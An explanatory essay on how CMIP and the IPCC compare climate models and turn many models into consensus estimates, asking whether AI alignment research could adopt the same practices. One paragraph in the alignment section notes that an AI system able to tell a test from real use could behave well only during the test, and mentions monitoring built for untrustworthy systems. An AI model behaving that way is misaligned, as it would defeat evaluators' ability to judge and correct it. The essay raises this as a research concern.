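# Climate model intercomparison and the IPCC as a template for pluralism and consensus in AI alignment

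## Climate models, alignment research and the question of comparing them

A climate model is a computer simulation of the atmosphere, ocean, ice and land. Its builders start from physical laws and add approximations for whatever the computer cannot resolve. Dozens of institutes maintain such models, and under the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) they run the same experiments and share the output. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses the resulting research, along with much else, and reports to governments. Researchers in AI alignment try to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Like climate scientists, they must judge a system before anyone can test it, and they hold competing views of how it will behave. Whether they should borrow all or part of the climate scientists' arrangement depends on how it works and on how strong the evidence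 is when many models agree.

### What goes into a climate model

Every climate modelling group starts from the same physics, including laws such as the conservation of energy and the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids like air and seawater move. Computers can only approximate the solutions, and Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2018), an explainer from a British climate news site, describes how they do it. Modellers divide the atmosphere and ocean into boxes called grid cells. In a fairly coarse global model, cells are around 100 km across and stacked in dozens of layers through the atmosphere and ocean. The program calculates temperature, pressure, humidity and wind speed for every cell. It then steps forward by about half an hour of simulated time and repeats the calculation, until it has covered decades or centuries. Storms form in the simulation because the physics in neighbouring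 cells produces them, without a programmer writing them into the code.

Smaller cells would capture more, but doubling the resolution takes roughly ten times the computing power. The grid is therefore too coarse to capture a good deal of weather, especially clouds. A single cloud is far smaller than a cell 100 km wide, so the equations for that cell cannot represent it. Modellers instead use a simplified formula, called a parameterisation, to estimate the cloud in a cell from things the model does calculate, such as the cell's temperature and humidity.

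Competent groups make different choices at this point. Katzenberger, Perez-Carrasquilla and colleagues, in *Developing Guidelines for Working with Multi-Model Ensembles in CMIP*, list the choices that differ between centres: the shape of the grid, the numerical method for solving the equations, and the parameterisations. Some parameterisations rest on settled theory, but those for clouds and turbulence do not, so two groups can write different formulas without either making a mistake. Each group then tunes its model by adjusting uncertain numbers in the formulas until the simulated climate looks acceptably like the real one, which involves more choices.

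Low clouds mostly cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, while high clouds mostly warm it by trapping heat. Allan, Arias and colleagues explain in *Frequently Asked Questions*, a companion to the IPCC's sixth assessment report, that global models long disagreed about clouds over the subtropical ocean, including whether their changes would add to warming or offset some of it. The IPCC has since concluded from better observations and finer simulations that changes in clouds will, on balance, add to warming. How much they will add is more uncertain than for any other climate feedback, meaning a change that warming causes and that then strengthens or weakens the warming.

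### Forcing, projection and climate sensitivity

A forcing is an outside influence that changes the climate, and modellers supply it as input. Greenhouse gases are the best-known example. Others include changes in the sun's output and the fine particles that volcanoes and burning fuel put into the air. Scientists measure a forcing in watts per square metre at the top of the atmosphere, and it is positive if it warms the planet and negative if it cools it.

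Modellers can estimate the forcings of past centuries from records, but they have to assume future ones because emissions depend on what people do. A projection is a forecast that holds only if emissions follow a stated path. Dingley, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Guest post*, describe seven such paths, or scenarios, for the current round of CMIP. The medium scenario assumes that climate policies stay as they were in 2025, the high one that governments roll them back, and the very low one that emissions fall fast enough to hold warming close to 1.5°C by the end of the century. None of the seven is a prediction, so if emissions fall faster than a scenario assumed and the world warms less than projected, that does not mean the model was wrong. Projections are also hard to check because actual emissions rarely follow any scenario exactly.

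Equilibrium climate sensitivity takes the choice of scenario out of the matter. It is the eventual global warming after carbon dioxide in the air is doubled. Sherwood and Forest (2024), in *Can uncertainty in climate sensitivity be narrowed further?*, give a simple equation that shows where the number comes from:

C × dT/dt = F − λT

T is the warming so far, F is the forcing, and C is the heat capacity of the climate system, most of it in the ocean. λ (lambda) is the extra heat the planet loses to space for each degree it warms. The planet warms until this extra heat loss matches the forcing. The left side is then zero, and T equals F divided by λ. Doubled carbon dioxide gives a forcing of about 4 watts per square metre, so the climate sensitivity is about 4/λ, or 3°C if λ is 1.33.

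Feedbacks act through λ. Melting Arctic ice uncovers dark water, which absorbs more sunlight, and this lowers λ. Cloud changes that add to warming also lower it. Because the equation divides by λ, a small drop in λ can raise the sensitivity a lot. Lowering λ from 2 to 1.33 raises the sensitivity from 2°C to 3°C, and lowering it by slightly less, from 1.33 to 0.8, raises the sensitivity to 5°C. The equation is simplified (in reality both C and λ change as the ocean takes up heat), but it explains how two defensible cloud formulas can produce very different climates. According to *Global warming unlikely to be small*, from the Met Office, Britain's national weather service, the models built for the IPCC's sixth assessment had sensitivities from 1.8°C to 5.6°C, and the Met Office's own latest models were near the top of that range. The IPCC's best estimate is 3°C, with at least a 90% chance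 that the true value lies between 2°C and 5°C.

### Three reasons why a projection is uncertain

A family estimating its heating bill for one winter ten years from now faces three unknowns. It doesn't know where it will want to set the thermostat, whether the winter will be mild or harsh, or how much heat will escape through the walls, which two surveyors inspecting the same house may disagree about.

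Climate projections have the same three sources of uncertainty. The thermostat corresponds to future emissions, which depend on human choices. The harshness of the winter corresponds to natural variability, the fluctuations that the atmosphere and ocean produce without any forcing. Hawkins and Sutton (2009) point out in *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions* that these fluctuations can reverse a warming trend for a decade or so. The surveyors correspond to the climate models, which respond differently to the same forcing.

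Hawkins and Sutton also measured the three. They took temperature projections from 15 models under three emissions scenarios and fitted a smooth curve to each run. They treated the curve as the model's response to forcing and the wiggles around it as natural variability. How far the curves varied from model to model gave the uncertainty from models, and how far the all-model averages varied from scenario to scenario gave the uncertainty from emissions. The total is the sum of the three variances. Deser, Maher and colleagues, in *Partitioning climate projection uncertainty with multiple large ensembles and CMIP5/6*, later repeated the exercise on newer models. For the sixth phase of CMIP they mapped the uncertainty in ten-year average temperatures across the world. Averaged over the globe, the shares were these, with natural variability as the remainder:

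| Source of uncertainty | 1 decade ahead | 4 decades ahead | 8 decades ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future emissions | 2% | 26% | 54% |
| Natural variability | 58% | 9% | 1% |
| Differences between models | 40% | 65% | 45% |

The pattern is more trustworthy than the percentages, which reflect the particular set of models as much as the climate. For the previous generation of models, the share that came from differences between models was 26% at four decades, compared with 65% for the newer ones. Part of the gap is an artifact of the scenarios, which began to diverge in 2005 for the older models and in 2014 for the newer ones. But the newer models also cover a wider range of climate sensitivities.

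The sources also differ in how far research can reduce them. Climate science cannot settle future emissions, and scenario writers attach no probabilities to their scenarios. Chaos limits predictions of natural variability beyond the next decade or so, although Hawkins and Sutton expected that starting the models with accurate ocean measurements would bring some gains within that time. Only the differences between models can, in principle, be reduced for projections of any length, because they come from imperfections in the models. To reduce these differences, researchers first have to see them clearly, which requires running the models under the same conditions.

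### Who runs the models and who assesses the results

CMIP supplies those conditions. This World Climate Research Programme project specifies a set of experiments, and modelling centres carry them out on their own models and publish the results in a standard form. Its seventh phase is under way, and Dingley and colleagues expect more than 30 centres to contribute over five million gigabytes of data. *An evolving Coupled Model Intercomparison Project phase 7 (CMIP7) and Fast Track* (Dunne, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) names four uses for the results: testing and comparing the models, basic research, exploring plausible futures, and informing policy. The IPCC, which the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up in 1988, has 195 member governments and runs no models. By its own account (IPCC, 2024), it assesses published literature, does no research itself, and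 points out where knowledge is well established and where the literature holds several perspectives. Hundreds of scientists write its reports as volunteers.

Ordinary research links the two bodies by turning the runs into papers that the IPCC can assess. In January 2027, for example, the ocean and climate research programme CLIVAR will bring researchers together in Boulder, Taipei and Tokyo to check the first CMIP7 simulations against observed trends. It wants papers to follow before the IPCC's deadline of 15 March. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reported that governments agreed the IPCC's 2027 budget in early December 2026 but put off a decision on when the next reports will appear. This division of work causes friction because the modelling centres have had to plan around a date that keeps changing.

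### Alignment research and what it might copy

Developers train the most capable AI systems rather than writing out their behaviour line by line, so a system can learn something other than what its developers intended, and they may not notice. Alignment researchers are working on several kinds of remedy. Some refine the training, for instance by rewarding answers that human judges approve. Others study a system's internal calculations to find out how it produces its behaviour. Others expect some systems to turn out untrustworthy, and design monitoring and restrictions meant to work even on those. Researchers can test all these methods on current systems, but the methods must also work on systems that nobody has built yet, and today's evidence may not apply to them. For example, a system that can tell a test from real use could behave well only during the test. Researchers disagree about which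 methods will work on future systems, and some doubt that any current method will.

The word "model" complicates the comparison. A climate model describes the planet, while in the AI industry a "model" is usually the AI system itself, the thing researchers want to understand. Ten AI systems from ten companies are closer to ten planets than to ten models of one planet, so the counterpart of a climate model in alignment has to be something else, perhaps an explicit account of how an AI system could come to do harm.

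With that caution, the question is whether alignment research could, like climate science, keep many models, define common experiments for them, and report where the results agree and disagree. Climate science did not adopt these three practices all at once, and alignment research would not have to either.

Climate science has many models largely by circumstance. Katzenberger and colleagues count over 84 models from at least 43 institutes in CMIP's archives. They call the collection an "ensemble of opportunity", the field's term for a set of whatever simulations the centres had to offer, not designed to cover the range of plausible models. Some of the newer groups run adapted versions of older models. Copying this plurality in alignment would mean keeping several approaches going even when one looks best. Alignment researchers already hold many views, so the harder question is whether those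 views differ enough for their agreement to count as evidence.

Climate scientists built models before they agreed on common experiments. Katzenberger and colleagues write that early comparisons of climate models lacked a clear experimental strategy, and the first systematic international framework dates from 1990, when modellers began to compare simulations of the atmosphere alone. Unless groups use the same inputs, a difference between two results may come from either the models or the inputs. An alignment version would need rival groups to agree in advance on what to run and what to measure, which they might find difficult because they disagree about what a dangerous failure would look like.

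The consensus report is older than the common experiments. In 1979 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences under Jule Charney estimated climate sensitivity with only two early global models available. According to Sherwood and Forest, the committee considered how processes missing from the models could raise or lower the estimate, then kept the models' average as its best guess and put a wide range around it, 1.5°C to 4.5°C. The IPCC still gave that range in 2013, when there were dozens of models. It narrowed the range in 2021 by combining evidence from ancient climates, recorded warming and the physics of feedbacks, and for the first time chose not to treat the models as a line of evidence in their own right.

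## How CMIP keeps many models and makes them comparable

Until the 1980s, the people who built a climate model were usually the only ones who analysed it. This changed with model intercomparison projects (MIPs), in which many groups run an agreed set of experiments on their own models. Durack, Taylor and colleagues write in *The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP)* that MIPs led modelling groups to run the same experiments and let other researchers study the output. Most of CMIP's present rules grew out of these two practices and the trouble organisers had in extending them.

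### How the rules developed

In the 1980s, researchers compared the computer codes that climate models use to calculate how heat radiation passes through the air. Even for a cloudless sky, the codes' results differed by 30 to 70 watts per square metre, while the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide is about 4. FANGIO, later that decade, was the first internationally coordinated experiment with whole models of the atmosphere. Its organisers imposed the same change in sea surface temperature on 19 model configurations, which let them identify clouds as the source of most of the differences in the models' climate sensitivity.

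The 1990 Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project (AMIP) compared atmosphere models alone. It went further than FANGIO, which had simulated a perpetual July, by covering the ten years from 1979 to 1988. Every group used the same sea temperatures, sea ice, strength of sunlight and carbon dioxide level. Many groups had their first chance to run their model for longer than a year, using computer time from a US research programme. Groups submitted 27 model configurations, and 26 teams each studied one aspect of the results.

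AMIP could not simulate climate change, because its ocean temperatures were an input. CMIP, which took shape after a workshop in October 1994, added a simulated ocean that could warm and cool with the air ("coupled" refers to this link). Its first phase held the climate steady, and its second, announced in 1997, raised carbon dioxide by 1% a year. In 2000 the organisers asked for much more data, including daily values, and it soon became clear that contributors and users needed common file formats, variable names and units. The third phase, which the modelling centres endorsed in 2003, was designed to meet that need and to make the data open. It also included CMIP's first simulations of the twentieth century, which researchers could check against the observed record.

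By its sixth phase, CMIP6, CMIP had become too large. It endorsed 22 MIPs, each with its own experiments and data requests. Dunne and colleagues report that the modelling centres came to see these as a single demand, and that many tried to finish everything in time for the IPCC. For the seventh phase, CMIP7, the organisers kept a small compulsory core and made the rest optional.

### Taking one model through CMIP7

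A centre entering a new model in CMIP first has to let the model's climate settle, because the deep ocean can take thousands of simulated years to reach a balance. Until then the model drifts, and the drift can be mistaken for climate change.

The centre then runs the DECK (Diagnostic, Evaluation and Characterization of Klima, the German word for climate), a set of experiments required for taking part in CMIP. In the control run, greenhouse gases, land use and air pollution stay at their 1850 levels, so any change in the simulated climate is either natural variability or drift. The other coupled runs branch off from year 100 of the control or later, which gives users at least a century of undisturbed climate in which to measure the drift.

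Two runs change only carbon dioxide. In one it rises by 1% a year and doubles in about 70 years. In the other it quadruples at once and stays there. Researchers use this second, unrealistic run to estimate the model's climate sensitivity, using the equation in the previous section, C × dT/dt = F − λT. The left side is the rate at which the planet is gaining heat. When they plot each year's heat gain against that year's warming, the points fall close to a straight line, and the final warming is the point where the line reaches zero heat gain. Quadrupling is two doublings, and each adds about the same forcing, so the climate sensitivity is roughly half the final warming. The line bends somewhat because λ changes as the ocean warms, so CMIP7 recommends running this experiment for 300 years, up from 150.

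Other DECK runs use only the model's atmosphere. One is the old AMIP experiment, which helps to separate errors in the simulated atmosphere from those in the simulated ocean. Three more keep sea temperatures and sea ice at their pre-industrial state while changing the gases and particles in the air. Because the sea surface cannot warm, the change in the planet's energy balance is close to the forcing. Researchers need to measure the forcing in every model because two models can calculate different forcings from the same carbon dioxide. CMIP7 requires these three runs, which CMIP6 only encouraged.

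The historical run covers 1850 to the end of 2021 and uses the best available record of greenhouse gases, volcanic eruptions, sunlight, land use and pollution. One run is enough to take part, but CMIP encourages several, started from different points in the control run, because the differences between them show how much of a trend could be due to natural variability.

Specialist teams compile the forcing record, and every modelling centre downloads the same files. This removes one reason for models to disagree, but it also lets one mistake enter many models at once. In February 2026, CMIP (2026) told modelling centres that someone in the community had noticed a jump between the ozone data for the control run and those for the historical run. The corrected file contained about 10% more ozone over the historical period. CMIP's leaders asked centres that take ozone as an input to repeat the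 affected simulations if they could. In April, centres learned that one version of the emissions files for two of the scenarios had set emissions from fires to zero. Comparing the models with one another might never have exposed either error, since all the models using a file would have been wrong in the same direction.

After the historical run, centres produce the projections. CMIP asks them to start with the high and very low scenarios, which mark the two ends of the range. Researchers who study regional climates, ice sheets and the effects on people need both before they can begin their own simulations.

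To publish its output, the centre must register its model, the model's components and its grids, and answer a standard set of questions about how the model works. Other modellers review the answers. The centre also converts the output to CMIP's format and checks it with software. The files then go into the Earth System Grid Federation, a network of data archives where anyone can download them for free. CMIP depends on this network but has no formal agreement with it. In *Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) and WCRP-ESMO Infrastructure Panel (WIP)*, Dunne (2026) raised this gap with the committee that oversees CMIP's parent programme.

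Once the output is in the archive, a new tool called the Rapid Evaluation Framework can compare it with observations and publish the results beside the data. Such evaluation took much longer in earlier phases. To take part in CMIP, modelling groups must meet conditions on experiments, documentation and file formats, but their models do not need a minimum score for realism.

The division between CMIP's rules and the centre's own choices looks like this:

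| | CMIP sets | The centre chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The questions its description must answer | Grid, formulas and tuning |
| Starting state | 1850 conditions for the control run | How to let the model settle |
| Experiments | The DECK | Which scenarios and other optional experiments to add |
| Forcing | The data files | Whether to supply carbon dioxide as a concentration or as emissions |
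| Number of runs | At least one of each DECK experiment | How many more |
| Output | Format, variable names and quality checks | When to publish |

Giving models carbon dioxide emissions instead of concentrations makes them less comparable. Each model must then calculate how much of the gas stays in the air, and in CMIP6 the results for 2014 ranged from 15 parts per million too low to 20 too high. Two models may therefore warm differently because their forests and oceans absorb different amounts of carbon dioxide, even if they respond identically to a given concentration. CMIP accepts this because governments set targets for emissions, not for concentrations. It still requires every model to do the two idealised carbon dioxide runs with set concentrations, so researchers can separate differences in carbon uptake from differences in the response to carbon dioxide.

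### Why there are so many models

National governments pay for the modelling centres, and Dunne and colleagues describe participation in CMIP as ad hoc, resting on "national funding with diverse priorities". CMIP has had a permanent office since 2020, but the office does not pay for the models. A country with its own centre has people who can study its monsoon or coastline, which is one reason not to rely on a neighbour's model.

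This way of funding models produces variety, but not where it is most needed. *For a Pluralism of Climate Modelling Strategies* (Baldissera Pacchetti, Jebeile and Thompson, 2024) points out that institutions in or studying Europe and North America have better data, more money and more computing power than those in or studying Africa. The paper gives this as one reason models perform better for some regions than others.

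CMIP manages the experiments but not the diversity of the models. While designing CMIP7, its organisers considered managing both by choosing in advance which models should run which experiments. CMIP6 officially had over 100 models, including several configurations of the same underlying model, and running them all took a great deal of computing, energy and staff time. There was also a case for being selective because some CMIP6 models simulated faster warming over the past century than actually occurred, and many shared code with others.

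They decided against it. Related models can behave very differently. The American model CESM2 and the Norwegian NorESM2-LM have nearly the same atmosphere component, yet their climate sensitivities were 5.2°C and 2.5°C. A model with an implausible sensitivity may still simulate other things well. The decisive objection was that nobody can tell how a new model will respond until someone has run it, so a committee choosing in advance would have had no results to base its choice on. Dunne and colleagues instead suggest that centres voluntarily use the Rapid Evaluation Framework to see which kinds of behaviour the ensemble lacks, and contribute simulations that fill the gaps.

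### CMIP7 in late 2026

Besides the DECK, CMIP7 has two layers of experiments. In the larger one, groups of researchers called community MIPs design experiments around their own questions. CMIP lists 42 of these groups, on subjects from sea ice to ancient climates. In CMIP6 it endorsed MIPs and put them on a common timetable, but it no longer does either.

The smaller layer, the Assessment Fast Track, is a selection of optional community experiments that the IPCC and other assessments are likely to need soon. It includes the scenarios, as well as experiments that isolate causes. For example, a centre can rerun the historical period with only greenhouse gases changing, then only polluting particles, then only the sun and volcanoes. Comparing these with the full historical run shows how much each contributed to the warming so far.

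Besides the high, medium and very low scenarios described in the previous section, there are four new scenarios, which differ mainly in when emissions fall. Dingley and colleagues describe a high-to-low scenario, in which emissions climb as in the high one and then drop steeply to net zero by 2100, and a medium-to-low one, in which they decline gradually to net zero by about the same date. The low scenario is likely to keep warming below 2°C but does not bring it back to 1.5°C this century. In the low-to-negative scenario, warming slightly overshoots 1.5°C and then falls, because people remove more carbon dioxide from the air than they emit. Researchers can use this scenario to study whether damage such as melting ice sheets would reverse once temperatures came down. Van Vuuren and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, also plan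 extensions to 2500, since some of these changes take centuries.

CMIP6's highest scenario, SSP5-8.5, has no successor as extreme. The scenario designers now consider its emissions implausible, given the falling cost of renewable energy, the spread of climate policy and recent emission trends. Their judgement was about future emissions, not about how strongly the climate responds to them. Dingley and colleagues note that the change nonetheless prompted misleading commentary, including from the US president, Donald Trump. According to CMIP, warming under the new high scenario could still pass 4°C by 2100 if the climate turns out to be sensitive. The bottom of the range has moved too, because emissions in the 2020s did not fall as fast as the lowest of the old scenarios assumed, and the designers now think some overshoot of 1.5°C looks unavoidable.

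The archive was due to accept CMIP7 output on 11 May 2026 but wasn't ready until 4 June. In mid-November, EERIE, a European project on detailed ocean modelling, ran an online seminar called *All things CMIP7* (2026). Speakers presented results from data that centres had submitted or were still preparing, including output from a Met Office model. CMIP had recommended that centres publish most of their fast-track data by the end of the year so that IPCC authors could use them.

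### A few large models or several kinds

Some climate scientists think dozens of models of this type are the wrong thing to fund. Palmer and Stevens (2019), in *The scientific challenge of understanding and estimating climate change*, accept that greenhouse gases are warming the planet. They argue that confidence in this comes mostly from basic physics and simple models, whose results the large models have confirmed, but that the large models fail at the next task, predicting what will happen in particular places.

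Palmer and Stevens base their argument on the size of the models' errors. Graphs of global warming usually show each model's change from its own average, and on that measure the models follow the observations well. But the global temperatures they simulate differ from one another by two to three times as much as the world has warmed. Regional results are worse. In three leading models from CMIP's fifth phase, the error in present-day summer rainfall was larger than the projected change across wide areas, in places more than 20 times larger. Palmer and Stevens conclude that the models have improved too slowly over about thirty years.

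Palmer and Stevens want models with grid cells about 1 km wide, which could simulate large storm clouds and ocean eddies directly instead of through parameterisations. This means few models, because each would need so much computing power. If doubling the resolution takes ten times the computing power, going from 100 km cells to 1 km cells takes about four million times as much. They therefore call for a multinational effort. Palmer suggested a budget of around $100 million a year, according to the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's *A CERN for Climate Change*.

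The plan has since grown. In *Earth Virtualization Engines (EVE)*, Stevens, Adami and colleagues (2024) propose three to five international centres, each costing about €300 million a year and needing around 50 megawatts of power. The total cost would be €0.9 billion to €1.5 billion a year. They chose this range because fewer centres would provide too little variety in modelling approaches and too little contact with users, while more would run short of skilled staff and money. Each centre would produce small ensembles at kilometre scale and larger ones at coarser resolution, and would train local researchers to use the results.

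Baldissera Pacchetti and colleagues dispute the assumption that finer models lead to better decisions. They argue that people deciding what to do about climate change ask different kinds of questions, and that no single kind of model answers them all, so improving one kind doesn't remove the need for the others. A detailed global model can help a company choose where in Europe to build a wind farm. A storyline, which is a physically consistent account of how one event could unfold in a warmer world, may work better for explaining to the public how the risk of a certain kind of storm is changing. For large-scale risks that involve vegetation or human behaviour, they favour simpler Earth system models, which represent air and water in less detail and so can include more of the other processes. Machine-learned models are a further option.

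They also doubt that extra detail reliably makes models more useful. Improving one part of a model can make another part perform worse. For a town planning its sea defences, uncertainty about how far the sea will rise may outweigh any gain from a more detailed map of local weather. And as competitive models become more expensive, fewer groups can afford to enter CMIP, which leaves the ensemble smaller and less varied.

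Stevens and colleagues write that their new centres would complement existing models and "cannot be funded at their expense", since the centres would depend on a healthy research community for trained staff. In *The need for pluralism in climate modelling* (2024), a shorter version of their argument, Baldissera Pacchetti, Jebeile and Thompson likewise do not ask anyone to stop developing global models or to divide funds equally. The other strategies are cheap by comparison, so diverting a small amount of money would fund a lot of variety.

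So each side would keep the other's models, but they disagree about whether to commit the money before anyone knows how well kilometre-scale models work. Palmer and Stevens admit that no theory can predict how far the errors would shrink, and conclude that the only way to find out is to build the models. They point to weather forecasting, where finer grids brought such large gains that nobody would go back to the grids of the 1980s. Baldissera Pacchetti and colleagues first want a better theoretical understanding of what such predictions require and what decision-makers need. The weather analogy is the best argument for building, but it is weaker than it looks because forecasters can check their work the next day, while a climate modeller may wait decades to learn whether a finer grid improved a projection. Models would also still need some parameterisations at 1 km. Those are reasons to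 build one or two such models and test them against today's climate before paying for five centres. The pluralists' case is also untested, since they show that different strategies have different strengths but not that anyone has made better decisions by using several.

The two sides also mean different things by variety. CMIP has many models of broadly one kind. Stevens and colleagues would add a few very detailed ones, while Baldissera Pacchetti and colleagues want more kinds of model. Comparing several models of one kind can show how much a result depends on details such as the cloud formula, but not what they all leave out. For example, nearly all global models take emissions as an input, so they cannot simulate how people respond to warming.

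### Does CMIP itself make models more alike?

Taking part in CMIP may further reduce the variety of models. Baldissera Pacchetti and colleagues argue that common experiments work best when models have the same purpose and produce the same kinds of output, and that the IPCC's needs reinforce those shared goals. A centre that built a very different model would find it harder to take part.

Workload may add to the pressure. Modelling centres bear most of the cost of CMIP, while much of the scientific credit goes to the people who analyse the data. Durack summarised the request from a community survey after CMIP6 as "reduce huge burden on modelling centres". The Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's *Coordinating climate modeling to stimulate climate science* describes a sharper complaint, made in a 2024 commentary by Bjorn Stevens, who helped to design CMIP6. He argues that CMIP has grown into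 an estimated $3 billion near-routine service for the IPCC and other users, running on equipment and staff meant for research, and that this stifles creativity. Staff who spend their time producing standard simulations have less time to try out a new kind of model.

The argument that CMIP makes models more alike is plausible, but it rests on incentives. Neither Stevens nor Baldissera Pacchetti and colleagues measure this effect, and it would be hard to measure because centres also borrow code and hire one another's staff for unrelated reasons. The burden on centres is better documented, and CMIP7's optional layers are a response to it. Even so, the compulsory part has grown slightly, with extra forcing runs and required documentation.

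Stevens would go further and separate the two jobs, with a permanent service producing routine projections and CMIP returning to research. Dunne and colleagues acknowledge the case for this but say that no centre, country or international body yet has the means to run such a service. CMIP has meanwhile outlined a "sustained mode", with forcing data and historical simulations updated every year and new projections every five years. If a permanent service took over routine projections, the remaining MIPs would be freer to run experiments that suit only a few unusual models.

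## What the spread of an ensemble measures

CMIP accepts any model that meets its technical conditions, and researchers then treat the submitted runs as an ensemble. The spread of an ensemble is how much its results differ from one another. Calculating it requires no measurements of the real climate, so on its own the spread describes only the models, even though it looks like a margin of error.

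Error is the distance between a result and the real climate. Ten models that share a mistake can have a small spread and a large error. Uncertainty is the range of values the real climate could take given everything scientists know, including evidence that doesn't come from models. To turn that range into probabilities, scientists must also decide how likely each part of it is.

The quickest way to turn an ensemble's spread into a probability is to count models. In 2001 Räisänen and Palmer treated the fraction of 17 models that passed a given level of warming as the chance of passing it. Tebaldi and Knutti (2007), in *The use of the multi-model ensemble in probabilistic climate projections*, compare this equal counting with a later method that gives more weight to models that match today's climate and agree with the other models. For Mediterranean winters at the end of this century, equal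 counting gives a 33% chance of more than 3°C of warming, while the weighted method gives 1%. Both figures come from the same runs under the same emissions scenario, so the difference comes entirely from what each method assumes about how the models relate to the real climate.

### A sample that nobody drew

A pollster can justify a margin of error by picking people at random from a known population. CMIP is an ensemble of opportunity, closer to a radio phone-in, because participation depends on each centre's interest, money and computing time. Nobody could draw a random sample of all plausible climate models, because no complete list of them exists.

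Tebaldi and Knutti pointed out that the next round of submissions could produce a different spread even if scientists had learned nothing new about the climate. They also expected the spread to understate the uncertainty, because modellers who are satisfied with a model's tuning rarely look for other settings that fit the observations equally well but project a different future. Knutti (2007) called the result a "collection of best guesses". If a hundred people guess a stranger's age, their guesses may span ten years even though most of them would admit that they could be off by fifteen. Tebaldi and Knutti concluded that the range of the models is probably a minimum for the uncertainty. At the time, several observational studies allowed for climate sensitivities well above that of any model in the ensemble.

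### Three kinds of ensemble

Modellers can also create an ensemble deliberately from a single model. They can start it many times from slightly different states of the atmosphere or ocean and let chaos drive the runs apart. Or they can change uncertain numbers in its formulas, such as the speed at which ice falls out of clouds. Lucarini (2011), in *Modelling Complexity*, and Katzenberger and colleagues both set these two kinds beside the many-model kind, because each explores a different uncertainty:

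| What varies | Uncertainty it samples | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Starting conditions, in one model | Natural variability | Any error in the model |
| Numbers in the formulas, in one model | The right values for those numbers | Errors in the formulas themselves, the grid or the numerical method |
| The model | How best to build a model | Other settings of each model, and whatever all the models leave out |

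The many-model ensemble also captures some of the uncertainty about settings and starting states, because its models differ in both. But each centre usually submits only one preferred setting, so the ensemble samples few of the possible settings. None of the three kinds of ensemble covers uncertainty about future emissions.

The most useful kind of ensemble depends on how far ahead the projection extends. According to the CMIP6 shares given earlier, runs that differ only in their starting conditions capture more than half of the uncertainty in temperature for the coming decade, but almost none of it for the end of the century, when emissions matter most. Those shares are global averages. In some regions, especially at high latitudes, natural variability still matters in the long term, as Landsberg, McAfee and colleagues (2026) note in *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate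 Ensembles*.

### One model in 414 versions

*Uncertainty in predictions of the climate response to rising levels of greenhouse gases* (Stainforth, Aina and colleagues, 2005) reports an ensemble of the second kind that produced climates far outside the range of the submitted models. The team changed six numbers in a Met Office model's formulas for clouds and rain, giving each two or three values that experts considered plausible. More than 90,000 volunteers ran simulations on their home computers. Each simulation covered 45 years: 15 to calibrate a simplified ocean, 15 under present conditions and 15 with doubled carbon dioxide. After removing unstable runs and averaging those with identical settings, the team had 414 versions of the model. It then dropped six that cooled because of a known flaw in the simplified ocean.

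The climate sensitivities of the rest ran from 1.9°C to 11.5°C, more than twice the range of the models in the IPCC's 2001 report. Most were near 3.4°C, the value for the unaltered model, but 4.2% were above 8°C. The team checked every version against observed temperature, air pressure, rainfall and heat exchange between air and sea, and none did worse than the ordinary models in CMIP's second phase. Changing one number at a time would have missed much of this range, because adding up the separate effects consistently underestimated the sensitivity of versions with several changes.

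Stainforth and colleagues did not offer the 4.2% as a probability, because the shape of the distribution depended on which numbers they had chosen to change and by how much. One of the six numbers controls entrainment, the rate at which a rising storm cloud draws in the air around it. When they left out all versions with altered entrainment, none of the remaining sensitivities exceeded 8°C.

Critics accepted the experiment but not the conclusion that such high sensitivities were plausible. RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, objected that other data, mostly from ancient climates, were evidence against them. Rodwell and Palmer (2007), in *Using NWP to assess climate models*, questioned whether the extreme versions were realistic even for today's climate. They cut entrainment to a fifth of its normal value in the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts model. They then started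 the model from observed weather and examined the first few steps of the forecast. Faulty physics makes a model's average forecast start drifting from the observations at once. Temperatures drifted by 0.61°C a day in the altered model, compared with 0.38°C in the normal one. Yet on a test of present-day climate like the one Stainforth's team had used, the altered model did better than some of the versions that team had accepted.

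This shows that the 2005 test was too easy, because errors can cancel out in a long-term average, but it doesn't rule out every extreme version. Rodwell and Palmer altered a different model, and their scoring would have given the low-entrainment version a weight of 0.18, compared with 0.28 for the normal model, without excluding it. Although the 11.5°C was never a good forecast, the experiment showed that a model can resemble today's climate about as well as its peers and still respond to carbon dioxide in a way that none of the submitted models did.

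### Where the truth sits among the models

Scientists need some idea of where the truth should fall within a spread before they can call it too wide or too narrow. *Understanding and Interpreting Climate Model Ensembles* (Annan and Hargreaves, 2011) describes two possibilities raised at an IPCC expert meeting in 2010. One is that the models scatter around the truth, as repeated measurements of a table scatter around its real length. The other is that the truth is statistically indistinguishable from the models, as if it were one more draw from the same distribution.

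The two readings make different predictions about the average of all the models. Suppose that the models are independent draws from a distribution with variance σ². If the truth is at the centre, the expected squared error of an average of n models is σ²/n, which shrinks towards zero as models are added. If the truth is one more draw, it has its own distance from the centre, and the expected squared error is

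σ² + σ²/n

Extra models reduce only the second term. They locate the centre of the distribution more precisely, but the truth is no nearer to it. Taking square roots gives the typical error of the average as a percentage of a single model's error:

| Number of models | Truth at the centre | Truth as one more draw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 50% | 79% |
| 25 | 20% | 72% |
| 100 | 10% | 71% |

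The average should beat a typical single model on either reading. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) noted that it does, both in seasonal forecasts and in simulations of the present climate, but this cannot settle which reading is right. The effect of adding models is more informative. *Reliability of multi-model and structurally different single-model ensembles* (Yokohata, Annan and colleagues, 2011) cites two studies from 2010 which found that the average of the models in CMIP's third phase does not converge on the observations as more models are added. The models' errors also tended to be in the same direction, whereas they would be uncorrelated if the models were scattered independently around the truth.

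If 25 models are scattered around the truth, scientists can report a range one fifth as wide as the models' spread. But if the truth is one more draw from the same distribution as the models, the range must stay about as wide as the spread, however many models they add.

### Testing the spread with a rank histogram

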